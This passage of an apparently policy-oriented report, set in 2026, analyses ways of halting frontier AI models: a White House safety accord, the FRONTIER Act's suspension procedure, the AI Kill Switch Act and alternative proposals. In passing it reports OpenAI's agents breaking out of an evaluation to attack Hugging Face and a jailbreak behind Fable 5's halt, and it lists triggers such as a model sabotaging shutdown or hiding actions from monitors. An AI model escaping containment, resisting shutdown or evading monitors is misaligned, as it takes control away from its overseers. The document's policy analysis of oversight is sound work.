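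Political systems explain less of the difference between countries than one might expect. China publishes its pass marks, while the United States classifies its threshold. India, a democracy, asked companies to get permission before release, and the British committee wants a regulator that could pause training, which China's 2023 measures do not regulate as such. Officials' fears also matter. The Chinese and Indian rules deal mostly with what a model says to the public, while the British institute deals mostly with what a model could help an attacker do. Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would have interested the institute, but it would probably not have affected a Chinese filing, because the published pass marks do not cover a chatbot's ability to find flaws in software.

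None of these procedures protects a country against a halt ordered in another country. British and Indian customers lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June along with everybody else, and neither government had a legal way to restore it.

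## What could replace case-by-case bargaining in the United States?

There are three alternatives to case-by-case bargaining. The White House and six companies agreed on a set of promises in September 2026, and two bills in Congress would give officials explicit power to halt a model. How much any of these would change depends on what exists now, which is disputed.

### Is this already a licensing regime?

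Critics on the right and the left say the current approach amounts to licensing. On 26 June, the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the June order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Later that summer, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argued that the administration's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The White House told CNBC in July that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

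The events of June and early July fit the critics' description better. OpenAI would not have launched GPT-5.6 as it did if it had been free to choose the timing and scope of the release, and Fable 5 came back only after Commerce agreed.

The evidence from the autumn is less clear. Officials were still approving trusted partners by name in mid-September, but there are no reports that they have refused a release since the summer, and Google and OpenAI gave their own reasons for the models they limited or held back. "Licensing" therefore fairly describes what OpenAI and Anthropic went through for about four weeks, but nobody has shown that it describes what happened afterwards.

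The current arrangement is worse than a licence in one respect, because an applicant for a licence can normally read the requirements and appeal against a refusal. The Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a broad release. The Center for American Progress worries that secrecy could let officials give only one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back the rival of a company in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have little chance of finding out.

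The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But it objects to a president having this power without limits, so it wants Congress to set limits in law.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, or whether a model does what its developer intends. They also agreed to give oversight staff the power to stop models from hacking into other systems, to let outsiders assess their controls, and to have an independent board committee review progress. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement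 with the government, did not sign.

The promises had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. CNA lists what they agreed to do:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum standards for those internal controls in place;
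- also by 31 January, "aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), called it nonbinding. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it could perhaps act against one that falsely told the public it had an auditor. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the Commission.

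The auditor is the most useful part of the accord but also the weakest, because each company hires its own and the published terms include no duty to send the findings to the government or the public. If an auditor found that a company's agents could escape from their test environment, its board might be the only one to hear about it.

Unlike the June order, the accord addresses the danger that models may act outside their instructions, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But it does not cover the dispute that halted Fable. It contains no test for when a jailbreak justifies a halt and no promise from officials to follow a procedure.

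### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. This seems to be the body that later reports call the administration's AI task force, since Faisal names Clayton as the task force's chair. Political Wire refers to "chairs", so he may share the job.

No reported law or order gives the group powers of its own. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies and does not regulate companies. So far the group has set dates with the six signatories and discussed threats with them. At the December meeting, the two sides repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread danger.

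The influence of Clayton's group probably comes from the departments behind it. If the group disliked a company's answer, Commerce could still send an export letter. A company talking to the group is therefore in much the same position as Anthropic was on 12 June, except that it now has a regular meeting where it can raise problems before they become urgent.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two days after Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI bill. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

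Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). No committee vote had been reported by early December.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers would have to publish a report on each new model's risks by the time they deploy it, and report serious incidents to Commerce within 72 hours. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by Commerce, to assess them at least every six months. The models themselves would not need a licence, so a company could launch one without waiting for anyone's consent.

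Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

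Under the bill, the Secretary could limit an order to certain users, uses or channels, or make it depend on whether a particular safeguard is in place. Commerce could therefore have let Fable stay online with a stricter classifier, which export controls were badly suited to requiring. The bill does not tell the Secretary to choose the narrowest order that works, but it comes close by requiring him to lift any part of an order that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk.

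An order would normally go through these steps:

1. Commerce gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. It can skip this step if it explains in writing why there is no time.
2. It issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would be enough. It lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request. Commerce has to show the developer the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order.
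4. Commerce can then issue a final order for 90 days, with a written finding, and renew it if it makes a new finding on current facts.

A developer can also ask at any time for the order to end, and Commerce has to answer within 14 days.

Under this procedure, Anthropic would have received the conditions for Fable's return in writing on 12 June 2026, the first day of the halt. Courts could review a final order, but they could review a provisional one only on a claim that the law itself or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional. It is unclear whether that exception would cover a retaliation complaint like the one Anthropic won against the Pentagon. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the day of the order, Commerce could have taken until 12 July to decide, and the provisional order could have run until 19 July. The actual halt ended on 30 June, so all 18 days would have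 fallen within the provisional stage. Commerce would have had to send Congress a copy of the order within three days, but would not have had to publish it.

Amazon's finding probably would not have met the trigger, since nothing public about it suggests an impending disaster on that scale. The argument over rival models would have continued, because the bill supports each side in part. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic, since anyone could use the weaker models that found the same flaws. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can get the information from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so Commerce would have argued that help from a competing chatbot is no excuse.

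The bill's "exclusive means" clause would bar everyone in the executive branch, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and a developer could sue if they tried. Its weak point is that it covers only restrictions made on that ground. Lutnick's June letter cited diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a later Secretary could cite it again and argue that the clause does not apply. The clause might also cover private requests like the one OpenAI accepted, but a developer that has just agreed to a request will seldom sue over it.

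Commerce could restrict open-weight models by stopping a developer from publishing the weights. The order would also apply to modified versions and, by default, to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly works with them to get around it. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights would usually be free to keep using them.

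States could no longer require developers to get approval for releases on grounds of catastrophic risk, or impose new auditing and incident-reporting duties of their own. Trahan has since been reworking this part.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced (Rep. Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026)). Their bill would require large providers of hosted AI to keep the technical means to stop a model, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order them to use those means after a "covered incident".

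The incident must have already happened. It could be a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. Amazon's test of Fable would not have qualified, because researchers had only shown what the model might do.

The trigger may also be too easy to meet. AI agents often misread instructions, and an official could describe a malfunctioning scheduling assistant as pursuing an unintended goal. The bill sets no minimum harm for that part of the definition, although the order must be proportionate to the incident, which would protect the developer from a shutdown over something trivial.

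Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). But its definition excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were being evaluated when they broke out. Homeland Security would probably answer that testing stops being structured once the agents attack a real company. The bill should say whether it covers such escapes, since they are the best-documented incidents so far.

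The bill's main strength is its range of measures. Homeland Security would have to consider rules that let a provider slow a model down, disable one capability, or move customers to a backup or an earlier version before shutting anything down. Moving customers to an older model would also ease the concern, reported by TechRepublic, that businesses could lose overnight a model they depend on. For Fable, this could have meant sending all requests to Claude Opus 4.8 for a few weeks, as Anthropic already did with risky ones.

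The protections for developers are weaker than in the FRONTIER Act. An order has no end date. The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the order stays in force while the petition is pending. The petition fails if Homeland Security does not answer within five days. The company can go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

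### Proposals from outside Congress

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps an override by Congress. Under its proposal, these limits would also cover open-weight models and apply "regardless of the authority used", which would close the gap that the FRONTIER Act leaves for export letters. The override would be difficult to design because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. A restriction that expires unless Congress extends it would avoid that problem.

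Some analysts at the Foundation for American Innovation want a more open procedure. Samuel Hammond would base the testing in the Commerce Department's civilian centre and let the NSA run a confidential benchmark to which anyone could submit a model. This would need no statute, and a small developer could learn its model's score without contacts at the White House. Hammond's colleague Dean Ball favours a federal law that would override state laws.

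| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened | A risk to national security, not defined further |
| Evidence | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Homeland Security's determination, reported to Congress | Mandatory disclosure |
| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None | Temporary, length not given |
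| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce; courts after the final order | Petition to Homeland Security; D.C. Circuit | Courts, perhaps Congress |
| Open-weight models | Covered, but nobody can recall published copies | Mostly outside, unless a large company hosts them | Covered |

The developers have been less specific. Anthropic and OpenAI both called the June order an important step. OpenAI added that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", according to Newsday. That is hard to reconcile with a framework that officials later kept secret from Congress and the public. Neither company said in its June statement who should be able to halt a model, although that part of a law would affect them most. By 30 November, the leaders of both companies were calling for stricter rules.

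### The Congress elected in November

Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Both bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

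Trahan may bring back the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Lau and colleagues also describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, whose more than two dozen members from both parties plan to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents. Outside Congress, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the power to halt catastrophically risky models.

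Congress has not settled who would handle a bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

Trump is the larger obstacle. He still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, according to Duball. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A president who wanted legal cover for future halts might accept a law that provided it, but probably not if the law's "exclusive means" clause took away the tools he already has.

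Congressional investigations are more likely than legislation in the short run, because a committee can issue a subpoena without the president's signature. The secret framework is an obvious subject for one. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needs to see the full framework to write good law. Committees could also ask for records of the calls on 12 June.

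### Objections to a statute

Fixed thresholds become outdated quickly because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. If the number needed for a given hacking skill halved every year, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations to train in 2026 would have an equally skilled successor in 2028 that took 0.75 × 10²⁶ and fell outside the FRONTIER Act. Covering the newer model would require a lower threshold, but the bill allows Commerce only to raise it, even though Commerce must take such gains into account. The Kill Switch Act's threshold, $100 million worth of computing, has a similar fault, though Homeland Security would have to update the definition every year and could lower it.

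Developers can still check a count of calculations in advance more easily than the NSA's secret test, so the simplest fix would be to let Commerce lower the threshold after public comment. Smaller developers would then be less certain whether the law will cover them.

Another objection is that regulation favours incumbents, who can afford lawyers and auditors. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to answer this with tiers. A company needs an annual outside audit only if it has earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, and it needs a licensed verifier only if those figures exceed $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. They argue that smaller innovators can then build technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape" (Rep. Obernolte's office). The emergency power has no such floor and applies to any developer above the compute threshold. But the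 current system favours incumbents more than the bill would, because large companies commented on the August framework in private, whereas Commerce would have to write its regulations through public notice and comment.

The most serious objection to a formal power is that officials will use it more often than an improvised one. Lutnick took a legal risk in June because a court might have ruled that using a hosted model is not an export. Under the FRONTIER Act, he could halt a model for weeks without that risk.

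Officials might not need to issue many orders. In the bargaining example used earlier, a developer that minded a day of halt three times as much as a day of planned delay agreed to wait 13 days if it thought the chance of an 18-day halt was above about 24%. If the halt could last 45 days, a chance of about 10% would be enough. A private request would then put more pressure on a developer than it did in June, so the law would strengthen the bargaining it was meant to replace.

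The duty to inform Congress within three days works against this, and so does the high trigger, since few models will plausibly threaten 50 lives at once. But the trigger restrains officials only if someone can check in time whether it has been met, and the first check on a provisional order is a hearing run by the department that issued it. Congress could let a judge hear an urgent challenge to a provisional order within a few days. The order would stay in force while the judge decided, so this would hinder officials little in a real emergency.
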